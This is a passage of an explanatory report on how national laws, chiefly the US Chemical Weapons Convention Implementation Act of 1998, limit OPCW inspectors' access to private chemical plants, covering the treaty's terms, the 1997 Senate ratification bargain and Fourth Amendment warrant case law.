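# National Laws That Shield Firms from International Chemical Weapons Inspectors

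## What does the chemical weapons treaty require of private firms, and what does it leave to national law?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons and provides for international inspections to check that its members comply. It opened for signature in January 1993, came into force on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 member states. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty from The Hague, and many of the sites they visit are private chemical plants. Their powers inside a plant depend partly on the treaty and partly on the law of the country where the plant is located. Some countries have used that law to protect firms from parts of the inspection.

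### Why a weapons ban reaches ordinary factories

Under Article I, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons. Members also may not transfer or use them, and must destroy any stocks and weapons factories they own. *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, written when the US Senate was considering ratification, describes a text of 24 articles and three annexes. Broadly, the articles set out the obligations, while the annexes list the chemicals and give the rules for conducting inspections and handling confidential information.

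Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) defines a "toxic chemical" as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. This includes many industrial raw materials, so the drafters made the definition of a weapon depend on purpose. A toxic chemical or its precursor is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, according to the copy of Article II published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

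Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent used in inks and textile dyeing, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas, a blister agent used in the First World War. The chemical looks the same whatever its intended use. To determine whether a drum of it is intended for weapons, an inspector has to find out who made it, how much they made and where it went, and most of that information is available only from the firm.

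Article VI turns this into duties for governments. Every member has the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, but must ensure that nobody on its territory makes or uses them for anything else, and must open the relevant plants to verification. The basic rule on entry is in paragraph 9, under which each state "shall grant to the inspectors access to facilities" as the Verification Annex requires. That sentence places the duty on the state and does not mention firms.

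### Schedules and declarations

The treaty lists the chemicals of greatest concern in three schedules. The drafters chose these chemicals based on their toxicity, history of use in war and commercial usefulness, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents with very few peaceful uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities, and Schedule 2, which includes thiodiglycol, falls between the two.

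The treaty also covers "discrete organic chemicals", a category outside the schedules that has become important for industry. These include almost all carbon compounds. A plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of them a year is subject to verification even if it never handles a scheduled chemical. The threshold drops to 30 tonnes for compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements that also occur in nerve agents and mustard gas. The concern is the equipment more than the product, since a plant that makes one complicated organic compound may be able to make another.

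Verification starts with declarations, which are states' reports to the OPCW on the plants and chemicals that the treaty covers. For scheduled chemicals, states declare each year's expected activity before the year begins and its actual activity within 90 days of its end. Firms supply the underlying data. In Britain about 350 organisations a year do so, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), which ministers must lay before Parliament. Most of them are small users. In 2025, 253 organisations reported Schedule 2 or 3 activity too small for a full declaration, and the government passed those figures to the OPCW as national totals. Britain sets no minimum quantity for this reporting.

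In the table below, the British figures come from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and the minimum notice before a routine inspection comes from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Category | Minimum notice | UK organisations declaring past activity, 2025 | OPCW inspections in the UK, 1997–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | 1 | 23 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 9 | 48 |
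| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 0 | 8 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 120 hours | 66 | 93 |

In Britain, plants in the unscheduled category have received more inspections than those in all three schedules combined. Most of the unscheduled plants are run by commercial manufacturers with no connection to weapons, the kind of firm most likely to ask why a foreign official should see its production records.

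### Two kinds of inspection

In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared plant to check that its activities match the declaration and to look for any sign that it has been making Schedule 1 chemicals. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative. It counts over 5,500 OPCW inspections of all kinds, at military and industrial sites, in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. By then inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared. Britain received five routine inspections in 2025. Three were at plants making unscheduled organic chemicals, and inspectors took and analysed samples at one of those. The British government reported no incidents or unresolved issues.

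A state that wanted to hide a weapons programme would not declare the plant, so routine inspections would not cover it. The treaty therefore lets a member state that suspects a violation demand a challenge inspection on another member's territory. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules. A request may name any facility or location, declared or not, public or private. The requesting state must supply the information behind its suspicion and refrain from unfounded requests. Members should first try to settle doubts by asking each other for explanations, which are due within ten days, but the treaty does not require this before a request.

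The OPCW's Director-General passes a valid inspection request to the accused state at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The Council, a body of 41 member states, oversees the OPCW's work between annual conferences. To stop an inspection, three quarters of all its members must vote to do so, and they must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

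The voting rule strongly favours the inspectors. Stopping an inspection takes three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain or stay away. The Council's ordinary decisions on matters of substance need two thirds of all members in favour. If the drafters had required that majority to approve an inspection, only 14 members could have blocked one by voting against it or abstaining.

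The accused state keeps some control over the inspection. It must provide access within the site "for the sole purpose of establishing facts" relevant to the suspicion, but it may protect sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to the treaty. It may also propose alternatives to full access and negotiate limits on what the inspectors see, a practice known as managed access. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and every member state gets a copy.

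### Why the inspectors need a national law

The obligations described so far bind states. In many legal systems, a treaty gives officials no power over private companies until the legislature grants it. An inspector who arrives at a factory in Ohio or Gujarat has a mandate from the OPCW, but the manager will want to know which domestic law requires the company to let the inspector in.

Article VII of the treaty requires each member to adopt "the necessary measures" to carry out its obligations, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Each member must prohibit people and companies from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, back the prohibition with criminal penalties, and extend those penalties to its own nationals abroad. The treaty supplies no model statute, so a parliament can copy whole passages of the treaty into domestic law or write something quite different, as long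 as the result meets the obligations.

In practice, firms answer to the national law that implements the treaty. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, for example, requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to give the government information when it asks, and to let OPCW inspectors into their sites. A British manager who turned inspectors away would break the Act, but only Britain would be in breach of the treaty.

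The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) found that 166 of the 193 members had reported some implementing legislation by the end of July 2025, and that 130 of these had covered every measure on the OPCW's minimum list. Fewer states, 118, reported full provisions on access to facilities and other inspection powers, up from 95 in 2013, and another 12 reported partial ones. States report on themselves, and a law that grants access subject to conditions may still be counted as an access law. The OPCW asks for access provisions only from states that have declarable plants, and many members have none, so the shortfall is less alarming than the totals suggest. But a challenge inspection can take place anywhere. A state with no declared chemical industry must still give inspectors access if another member accuses it, and it may have no power under domestic law to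 do so.

Each member must set up or designate an office, called the National Authority, to deal with the OPCW. This office acts as an intermediary between the OPCW and private firms. By July 2025 every member except Somalia had one. India's is a fair example. According to an official statement reproduced on Indian Kanoon, an online library of Indian law, it collects data from industry, checks declarations for accuracy and completeness, coordinates OPCW inspections and protects confidential information. It also negotiates facility agreements, which fix in advance how inspectors will work at a particular site. A plant manager may therefore deal mostly with the National Authority and meet OPCW staff only when an inspection team arrives.

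### When does a national restriction break the treaty?

Article VII leaves a lot of room, but it does not let a state choose which obligations to accept. Two rules set the limit.

A reservation is a statement by which a state, on joining a treaty, excludes or changes the effect of a clause for itself. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXII Reservations*, the treaty allows no reservations to its articles, and none to its annexes that are incompatible with its object and purpose. A state could therefore in principle have reserved on some minor point in the Verification Annex, which contains much of the detail of inspection, but not on the duty to grant access in Article VI or on challenge inspections in Article IX. A domestic statute is not formally a reservation, and Article XXII does not make such a statute void. But it does mean that states lack the usual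 way of making an exception lawful in the eyes of other members.

The other rule comes from the general law of treaties. Under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, a state "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty. The one exception, in Article 46, is for a state whose consent to the treaty plainly violated a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. That exception does not apply to a statute that regulates inspections under a treaty the state has validly joined.

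Neither the United States nor India, the two countries that matter most here, is a party to the Vienna Convention, but both accept parts of it as customary law that binds all states, as the Wikipedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* notes. The rule in Article 27 is also much older than the convention, which dates from 1969. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which the United States won against Britain, the tribunal rejected Britain's defence that its own laws had given it too little power to stop shipyards from supplying warships to the Confederacy.

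National laws that protect firms do not always breach the treaty, because the treaty protects firms too. The OPCW's staff must avoid "undue intrusion" into peaceful chemical activities, inspect in the least intrusive way that still achieves the inspection's purpose, and request only the information they need. The Verification Annex also contains a clause on a state's constitutional rules about searches. A national law that repeats one of these safeguards carries out the treaty, but the safeguards do not justify a law that goes further, and the state cannot use such a law as an excuse for failing to comply.

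Neither the OPCW's staff nor its Executive Council can strike down a national law that conflicts with the treaty. The staff review national legislation against the treaty only when a state asks them to. The Council can ask a state to correct the problem within a set time, and can take grave and urgent cases to the United Nations. During an inspection, local officials and judges will normally apply the national law, even if it breaches the treaty.

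A national law can restrict inspectors at five points:

- entry: whether inspectors need the firm's consent, or a court's permission, before they go in;
- samples: what inspectors may take from a plant, and where laboratories may analyse it;
- refusal: whether a government may turn away an inspection that the treaty allows;
- coverage: which plants have to declare their activities and so become open to routine inspection;
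- secrecy: which business information a firm may withhold, and who may see the information it hands over.

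## Why did the US Congress add protections for firms?

American law restricts inspectors at most of these points, chiefly through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (the 1998 Act). In 1984, the US government had proposed inspections so intrusive that it called them unprecedented. The later restrictions resulted more from bargaining in the Senate than from any known demand from the chemical industry.

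### The offer of 1984

On 18 April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a US draft treaty banning chemical weapons to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In his speech, printed in the conference's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he argued that chemical weapons are easy to hide and that the plants that make them look much like ordinary chemical works. A ban would therefore deter cheats only if they ran a real risk of detection. He proposed an "open invitation", under which members would have to open sites to international inspectors at short notice. He said this openness would "come at a price" for every state, including the United States, but that his country was willing to accept it.

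The offer applied to "military or government-owned or government-controlled facilities". That covered practically every factory in the Soviet Union, where the state owned industry. Most chemical plants in the United States were privately owned and therefore not covered, so American firms had little to fear from the proposal as Bush described it.

Moscow immediately dismissed the draft, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, but it became the basis for the talks. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted mandatory challenge inspections without a right of refusal. Washington then had to face the prospect of foreign inspectors at American sites. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, still listed the conduct of challenge inspections as unsettled. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Bad Deal for America*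 notes that late in the negotiations the United States gave up its demand for inspections at any time and in any place. The 1993 treaty allowed managed access, which left inspections weaker than the United States had first proposed, but it also extended challenge inspections to private property, so they covered a much wider range of American sites.

### A deadline and a bargain

A US president needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. In *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997) give the fullest account of how Bill Clinton won those votes. All three worked at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that supported the treaty. They criticize the treaty's opponents harshly, and Clinton almost as harshly.

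Clinton did little to advance the treaty while his party held the Senate. The Republicans won control in the 1994 elections, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina, a determined opponent of the treaty, took over the Foreign Relations Committee. The Senate was due to vote in September 1996, during the presidential campaign. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate, advised his former colleagues against such "illusory" agreements, and the White House withdrew the treaty rather than risk losing the vote.

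On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th state to ratify the treaty, which meant that it would come into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. The White House now had a deadline, and its opponents could demand more concessions as the date approached. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, appointed nine Republicans to negotiate, most of them hostile or sceptical. The White House proposed 12 conditions on 29 January 1997. Helms replied in March with 21 that he considered essential, and threatened to keep the treaty in his committee unless they were met. Search warrants were among the last points to be settled.

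Helms also obtained two concessions unrelated to chemicals: a reorganisation of the State Department that he had sought for years, and a say over the payment of US debts to the United Nations. Clinton denied that these concessions were linked to the treaty, but his national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told reporters that in their place he would not believe the denial either.

On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. All 26 opponents were Republicans, and 29 Republicans voted in favour. The approval came with 28 conditions. The Senate had first voted down five others, which the treaty's supporters called "killers" because they would have prevented ratification. One would have barred inspectors from certain countries, and another would have required the President to certify high confidence that the treaty was verifiable. Each failed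 by 56 to 44.

### What the Senate required for firms

Since the treaty forbids reservations to its articles, the Senate used conditions that bind the President without changing the treaty's text. Most of the 28 conditions in its resolution (U.S. Senate, 1997) deal with money, intelligence, military defences and the Senate's own powers, but six directly concern firms.

| Condition | Subject | What the President must do |
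|---|---|---|
| 9 | Harm to chemical, biotechnology and drug firms from the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals | Certify before ratification, and every January, that there is no significant harm |
| 16 | Leaks of a US firm's confidential information by OPCW staff | Notify Congress, and withhold half the annual US contribution if the matter is not resolved |
| 18 | Analysis of samples | Certify before ratification that no sample will go to a foreign laboratory |
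| 21 | Help for firms before an inspection, from a Defense Department agency | Nothing; the Senate only expressed an opinion |
| 23 | Proposed additions to the schedules | Report on the effect on US industry and consult the Senate |
| 28 | Inspections to which a firm does not consent | Certify before ratification that officials will first obtain a warrant |

Two more conditions affect firms. Condition 3 required an oversight office within the OPCW, with yearly checks on how the organisation stores confidential data. Condition 12 states that nothing in the treaty requires or authorises action that the US Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". That wording may reassure American companies, but under the general law of treaties it has much less force for other members.

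The Senate added protections for sites in the United States but still wanted inspections of other countries suspected of violating the treaty. Condition 13 requires the President to seek a challenge inspection "on an urgent basis" when there is persuasive information that another member is violating the treaty in a way that threatens US security. Under Condition 28, if a foreign government sought a challenge inspection in the United States and the site's owner objected, American officials would first have to obtain a criminal search warrant.

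Clinton made the required certifications on 25 April, the day after the vote. His message to Congress, published as the White House's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (1997), follows the Senate's wording closely. For Condition 9, he certified that the treaty's limits were not significantly harming American firms, but the treaty did not come into force until four days later. The assurance was also narrow, because most Schedule 1 chemicals have little to do with legitimate commerce, as the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* notes. For Conditions 18 and 28, he made promises about how the government would act in future. Those promises did not give judges a procedure to apply or plant managers instructions to follow, so Congress still had to pass an implementing law.

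### The argument over firms

The treaty's opponents said inspections would burden honest companies and still fail to catch cheats. Spring (1996) made both complaints in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Both can be true, since a violator can hide its weapons while a law-abiding firm fills in the forms. But the remedies conflict, because a rule that eases the burden on American firms makes cheating harder to detect if other countries adopt it too.

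The constitutional objection was that the treaty would let inspectors into private businesses, whereas earlier arms agreements had affected governments and perhaps some weapons workers. Moore (1997), in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, also written for the Heritage Foundation, saw a threat to the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and to the Fifth, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. He counted trade secrets as property and feared that inspectors would take them without compensation. The promise of warrants did not satisfy him, because he thought companies with government contracts might have no right to object.

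In January 1997, Helms listed the primacy of the Constitution and the protection of confidential business data among his five main concerns. The fear of industrial espionage has some basis. An inspector who checks what a plant makes may also learn its production methods, and a rival firm could profit from that knowledge even if the plant has never broken a rule.

The cost estimates are harder to believe. Spring wrote that more than 7,700 American facilities might have to report or accept inspections, at a direct cost of up to $200 million a year. That averages about $26,000 per facility. Moore, citing the Commerce Department, put the paperwork at 2.9 to 9 hours per chemical. Even at $100 an hour, nine hours would cost $900, so a typical site would have to report on nearly 30 chemicals to reach $26,000 through paperwork alone. Inspections would add to the cost, but inspectors would not visit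 most sites in any one year.

Opponents also argued that the burden would spread well beyond chemical companies. The Heritage Foundation suggested that a farm using certain fertilisers or pesticides might face inspection. This seems far-fetched for routine inspections, at least for unscheduled organic chemicals, because the rules for those cover makers and not users. A challenge inspection of a farm would require another government to suspect a violation there.

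Small businesses featured heavily in the debate. In September 1996 the National Federation of Independent Businesses, which represented over 600,000 of them, wrote of its "serious concern" about new regulation. Opponents of the treaty then presented the federation as opposed to it too. Krepon and colleagues recount that the federation objected to this and said it now believed its members would not be affected.

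The treaty's supporters replied that it already protected business secrets, and that American companies had helped design and test the inspections. They worried more that other countries would copy the American exemptions. Michael Krepon, the Stimson Center's president, predicted that China, Russia and Iran would follow the American rule on samples. Amy Smithson, a chemical weapons specialist at the center, made the same argument about all the exemptions in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, an early 1998 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. If the United States shielded its own sites, she wrote, other governments would use the same excuses against inspections that Washington wanted.

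### Who wanted the exemptions?

Most of the evidence suggests that the push for added protections came from within Congress rather than from the chemical industry. Smithson reports that members of Congress objected to the treaty's inspection rules, which the industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had all accepted. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, led a coalition for ratification that included makers of drugs, pesticides and specialised organic chemicals. Its president, Fred Webber, testified for the treaty in April 1997 and, Smithson notes, was the only panellist at that hearing who spoke for companies that would routinely have to file declarations and undergo inspections.

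At times, politicians warned the industry about the treaty. In July 1996, aides to Helms and Lott called in company representatives and lectured them for an hour on the havoc they said it would cause. Shortly before the 1997 vote, Helms sent Republican senators reams of forms that he said firms would have to complete. Industry lobbyists took the real forms to the same offices. These were short, and companies had helped write them.

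The industry also had money at stake. Countries outside the treaty faced automatic limits on trade in some chemicals, and American exporters wanted to avoid those limits. Spring treated this as a discreditable motive, while Smithson presented it as one of the industry's ordinary reasons for support. It explains why companies wanted ratification, but not what they thought of each exemption. A firm could sincerely back the treaty and still welcome a warrant requirement that others had won. Smithson was also an advocate, and showing that business had no complaints helped her side. Even so, the lobbying that Krepon and colleagues describe was for ratification as a whole, and neither their account nor Heritage's names a company or trade association that asked for warrants, a ban on exporting samples or a presidential right of refusal.

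Moore credits the warrant language to Lott and Helms, and says that they compelled the administration to accept it. Two essays in the Stimson volume disagree about who was responsible for the condition on samples. Krepon blames the staff of the National Security Council, who in his view conceded the point before Republicans had insisted on it. Smithson writes that Senate staff insisted on the condition as extra protection for trade and security information, while White House staff believed that inspectors could resolve any doubts with a mobile laboratory in the United States. Both may be right, if the White House offered the concession early and Senate aides then refused to give it up. Smithson adds that some staff on both sides rejected proposals to soften the wording or put the condition to a separate vote.

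The President's power to refuse an inspection appeared in the implementing bill, not in the 28 conditions. In 1997, both houses approved language in the bill that would let him refuse a challenge inspection if it might threaten national security. Lott later said that Republicans had used the bill to fix "some additional problems" left over from the ratification deal.

### From a failed bill to a spending law

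Both houses of Congress passed versions of the implementing bill in 1997, but the House added an unrelated provision just before Congress went into recess. The Senate never voted on the addition, and the bill failed. According to Issues in Science and Technology, this meant that the United States was not fully complying with a treaty it had just joined, and that chemical companies lacked the rules they needed to file their declarations.

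In 1998 Congress tried again by attaching the treaty's implementing law to a bill that imposed sanctions on foreign suppliers of Iran's missile programme. Clinton vetoed the whole bill in June because he objected to the sanctions. Congress then put the implementing law into the Omnibus Consolidated and Emergency Supplemental Appropriations Act, which funded much of the government for the coming year. Clinton signed it on 21 October 1998, almost 18 months after the Senate had approved the treaty. Members of Congress who disliked the restrictions on warrants, samples and refusals could vote against them only by voting against the whole spending package.

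## Do international inspectors need a warrant to enter an American plant?

OPCW inspectors need a warrant only if the owner of the plant refuses to let them in. Owners can refuse without giving a reason. What the government must then show a judge depends on the kind of inspection. For a routine inspection, it has to show that the OPCW chose the plant under the treaty's ordinary rules. For a challenge inspection, it needs evidence that someone has broken the law, and much of that evidence would have to come from the country making the accusation.

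### Consent first

Section 305 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* sets out the procedure. Congress has not amended the section since, and it is now in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, which covers foreign relations.

The State Department, as the US National Authority, is the first to tell an owner about an inspection. For a routine inspection, it must send the owner and the operator written notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that. The notice names the inspectors and explains why the OPCW chose the site. For a challenge inspection, the Authority decides when to give notice, and the notice must include "all appropriate evidence or reasons" that the accusing state has supplied.

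The government must then ask for consent, which the owner, the operator or whoever is in charge of the site may withhold "for any reason or no reason". No warrant is needed if they agree. If they refuse, the government may apply to a federal magistrate judge, a junior judge whose duties include handling warrants. The judge hears only the government's side unless the government asks for a fuller hearing. Section 305 forbids officials to inspect without a warrant after a refusal but does not require them to apply for one, so any duty to try comes from the treaty.

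Two other sections protect the right to refuse. Section 302(a) prohibits facility agreements between the United States and the OPCW from limiting that right. Section 102 prohibits the government from requiring anyone to give up a constitutional right for any purpose related to the treaty as a condition of receiving a federal contract or benefit. This addressed one of the Heritage Foundation's complaints in 1997, that companies with government contracts might have no right to object.

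Section 306 makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse entry to an inspection "authorized by" the Act, or to disrupt or delay one. This appears to conflict with the right to refuse for no reason, unless the offence begins only once the government has a warrant. On that reading, a manager may refuse when officials ask for consent but breaks the law by keeping them out after a judge has signed a warrant.

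### The warrant for a routine inspection

When an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant. This is a court order for a regulatory inspection, and it requires no suspicion of a crime. The government's affidavit, or sworn statement, must cover the following points:

- the treaty is in force for the United States;
- the site has to file declarations and is open to routine inspection;
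- the inspection has the purpose that the treaty sets for that type of plant, such as checking a Schedule 2 plant's activities against its declaration;
- the items, documents and areas that the inspectors want to search or seize;
- the site has not had more than one routine inspection in the calendar year (this does not apply to Schedule 1 plants), and a visit to a Schedule 3 plant or a maker of unscheduled organic chemicals will not take the number of routine inspections in the country above 20;
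- the OPCW followed the treaty's rules in choosing the site, which means a weighted random draw for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, and an assessment of risk for Schedules 1 and 2;
- the earliest start and latest finish of the inspection;
- the inspection will keep to the treaty's time limits, unless the owner agrees to a longer one.

The government can complete nearly all of the affidavit from its own files and from what the OPCW tells it. If the affidavit is complete, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. Speed matters most for Schedule 1 plants, where the treaty's minimum notice is 24 hours. If the National Authority takes its full six hours to notify the owner, it has 18 hours left to receive the refusal and find a judge. For Schedule 3 plants, where the notice is 120 hours, it has 114 hours left.

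An owner might still gain something by refusing consent, because a warrant has to list the items and areas to be inspected and so may allow less access. If the owner consents and no facility agreement narrows the inspection, it may extend to everything on the premises that bears on compliance, including records, vehicles and production processes.

### The warrant for a challenge inspection

If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant. The government must show probable cause under oath and describe in detail the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The application must include any reasons the accusing state has given, the records and areas the inspectors want to see, the samples they want to take, and any other evidence of "probable cause to believe that a violation" of the Act has occurred or is under way. The judge is not required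 to issue this kind of warrant promptly, or at all.

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Type of warrant | Administrative | Criminal |
| What the government must show | The OPCW chose a declared plant under the treaty's rules | Probable cause to believe that someone has violated the 1998 Act |
| Likely source of the facts | Declarations and OPCW notices | The accusing state, and any US investigation |
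| The judge's task | Check that the affidavit is complete, then issue the warrant | Decide whether the evidence is strong enough |

The bill that senators introduced in April 1997 did not make this distinction, according to Hersey and Ventura's *Challenging Challenge Inspections* (1998). It offered one simple warrant for both kinds of inspection. A judge or other official had to issue it promptly if the treaty was in force, the site was open to that type of inspection and the government had followed the procedures. The Senate's condition on warrants, agreed a week later, required the stricter standard for challenge inspections, and Congress wrote that standard into the 1998 Act.

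### The court cases behind the two warrants

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only if they are based on probable cause, are supported by oath, and describe the place to be searched and the things sought. The framers had criminals and smugglers in mind, and for a long time it was unclear how the amendment applied to officials who check buildings for fire hazards or faulty wiring.

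In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), San Francisco had charged a man who refused three times to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to insist on one, but it also made such warrants much easier to get. The city needed only a reasonable public interest in inspecting the area, not a suspicion about his particular home, partly because housing inspectors look for unsafe buildings rather than evidence of crime. On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the rule to the parts of business premises that are closed to the public.

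*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) is a closer precedent for chemical plant inspections. Congress had allowed federal safety inspectors to enter almost any workplace without a warrant, and the government argued that employers could hide hazards while an inspector got one. The Court still required warrants, but said an inspector could obtain one by showing that the business had been chosen under a general, neutral plan. Section 305 applies the same reasoning to routine inspections, which is why so much of the affidavit concerns how the OPCW picks its sites.

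The Court has excused a few trades from the warrant rule, reasoning that people who enter a business with a long history of close supervision know that inspectors will come. Liquor and firearms dealers were the early examples. *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) added mines. The mining law required inspections of every mine, set their frequency, and required the government to seek a court order if an operator refused entry. *New York v. Burger* (1987) added yards that dismantle cars and set a three-part test. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, and inspections without warrants must be necessary to the regulation. The law must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice that they will be inspected and limiting the time, place and scope of each inspection.

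Whether chemical makers belong on this list is disputed. The law professor Ronald Rotunda argued in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Political and Constitutional Issues* (1998) that the Court had already ruled them out. He relied on *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), in which the Court recognised that Dow had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings. But that case was about photographs a federal agency had taken from an aircraft, which the Court allowed, so the remark about interiors did not decide the case. Hersey and Ventura, who also opposed the treaty's inspections, described the chemical industry as already heavily regulated and left it out of their argument.

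*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception harder to use. The city required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand and made refusal an offence. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because hotel keepers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The majority said the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries (liquor, firearms, mining and car dismantling) and declined to add hotels. It stressed that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public, which would be harder to say of a plant that makes nerve-agent precursors. Still, if Congress had relied on the exception in 1998, firms would have had a stronger case against its law after *Patel* than before.

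### Can a treaty override the Constitution?

A treaty cannot give American officials a power to search that the Constitution denies them. The leading case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). An American military court in England had tried Clarice Covert, a civilian, for killing her husband, an air force sergeant. An agreement with Britain allowed such trials, but the Supreme Court held that she was entitled to a jury. In the main opinion, which Rotunda quotes, Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can confer power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". Only three other justices joined that opinion, but none of the rest disputed the point, and courts have accepted it since.

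A prosecution under the 1998 Act reached the Supreme Court in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on the doorknobs and car of a woman who had an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a small burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the Act's ban on chemical weapons, and she received a six-year sentence. She argued that Congress could not use a treaty to punish the kind of local crime that the Constitution leaves to the states.

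The Court threw out the conviction on the narrower ground that the Act did not cover what she had done. It therefore left open whether a treaty can give Congress powers over local matters that it would otherwise lack, as *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) seems to allow. Three justices would have struck down the provision itself. *Bond* concerns the division of power between the federal government and the states, so it does not affect the rule in *Reid*, which protects individuals. Even if the Court narrowed *Missouri v. Holland*, Congress could probably still authorize inspections of commercial chemical plants, because it can regulate interstate commerce without a treaty.

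### Could Congress have done without warrants?

Lawyers had argued about this since before the treaty was finished. In a 1992 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, Stockton, Tanzman and Kellman looked for ways to make inspections under the draft treaty lawful. They saw no difficulty with federal sites, since the government has no Fourth Amendment rights against itself. For private plants with Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, they proposed a regulatory system strict enough to bring the plants within the *Burger* exception, so that routine inspections would need no warrant. They conceded that the draft did not meet the *Burger* test, because it did not specify how often inspectors would come and it let them read any document they considered relevant.

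They also proposed an alternative in which a judge would issue a warrant on proof that the plant was on the list of declared sites. Section 305 is a longer version of that idea. They wanted federal contractors that handled scheduled chemicals to consent to inspections as a condition of their contracts, but Congress forbade this in section 102.

Stockton and colleagues found challenge inspections harder to deal with, because these rest on suspicion and the Fourth Amendment protects people most strongly when officials suspect them of something. They opposed warrants for challenge inspections of declared plants, since a judge who refused one could put the United States in breach of the treaty. They accepted administrative warrants for undeclared sites. American negotiators held at the time that a state could deny access to such a site if its own law required it to, so a judge's refusal would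 not have broken the treaty as Stockton and colleagues expected it to read.

Rotunda thought any search under the treaty without a warrant would be unconstitutional. The treaty requires no neutral judge and no probable cause, and it lets inspectors decide what to look at. He compared this to the general warrants that British officials had used against American merchants and that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. He argued that if safety inspectors needed a warrant in *Barlow's*, foreign inspectors with wider powers must need one too.

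Rotunda also borrowed an argument from *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), in which the Court struck down Georgia's compulsory drug tests for candidates for office, partly because the tests were easy to evade. He saw the same flaw in the treaty, which lets inspectors examine vehicles leaving a site but exempts private passenger cars, so anyone with something to hide could take it out by car. This is a fair criticism of the treaty's effectiveness but an odd constitutional objection, since Stockton and colleagues had recommended the exemption to protect privacy.

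Pilon, of the libertarian Cato Institute, reached a similar conclusion in testimony to a Senate subcommittee before ratification. Drawing on an analysis by another law professor, John Yoo, he said that the inspections would probably fail the *Burger* test. He also disliked the test itself, and called the exception for regulated industries "pernicious to the core" because it lets the government weaken people's privacy simply by regulating them more. He and Yoo also objected under the Constitution's rules on appointing officials, because foreign inspectors would exercise public power over Americans without answering to any American authority.

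Yoo proposed that a federal judge issue a warrant before each search. Pilon doubted that this would help. "To the extent we render the Convention constitutional, it ceases to serve its purpose", he told the senators. His prediction now looks exaggerated for routine inspections, because the warrant Congress created is close to automatic, but it fits challenge inspections much better.

Hersey and Ventura examined that problem most closely, and they found no legal way around it. They were writing about the 1997 bill, which would have barred courts from blocking inspections and fined people up to $50,000 a day for refusing entry. They went through each exception to the ordinary warrant rules that the government might try:

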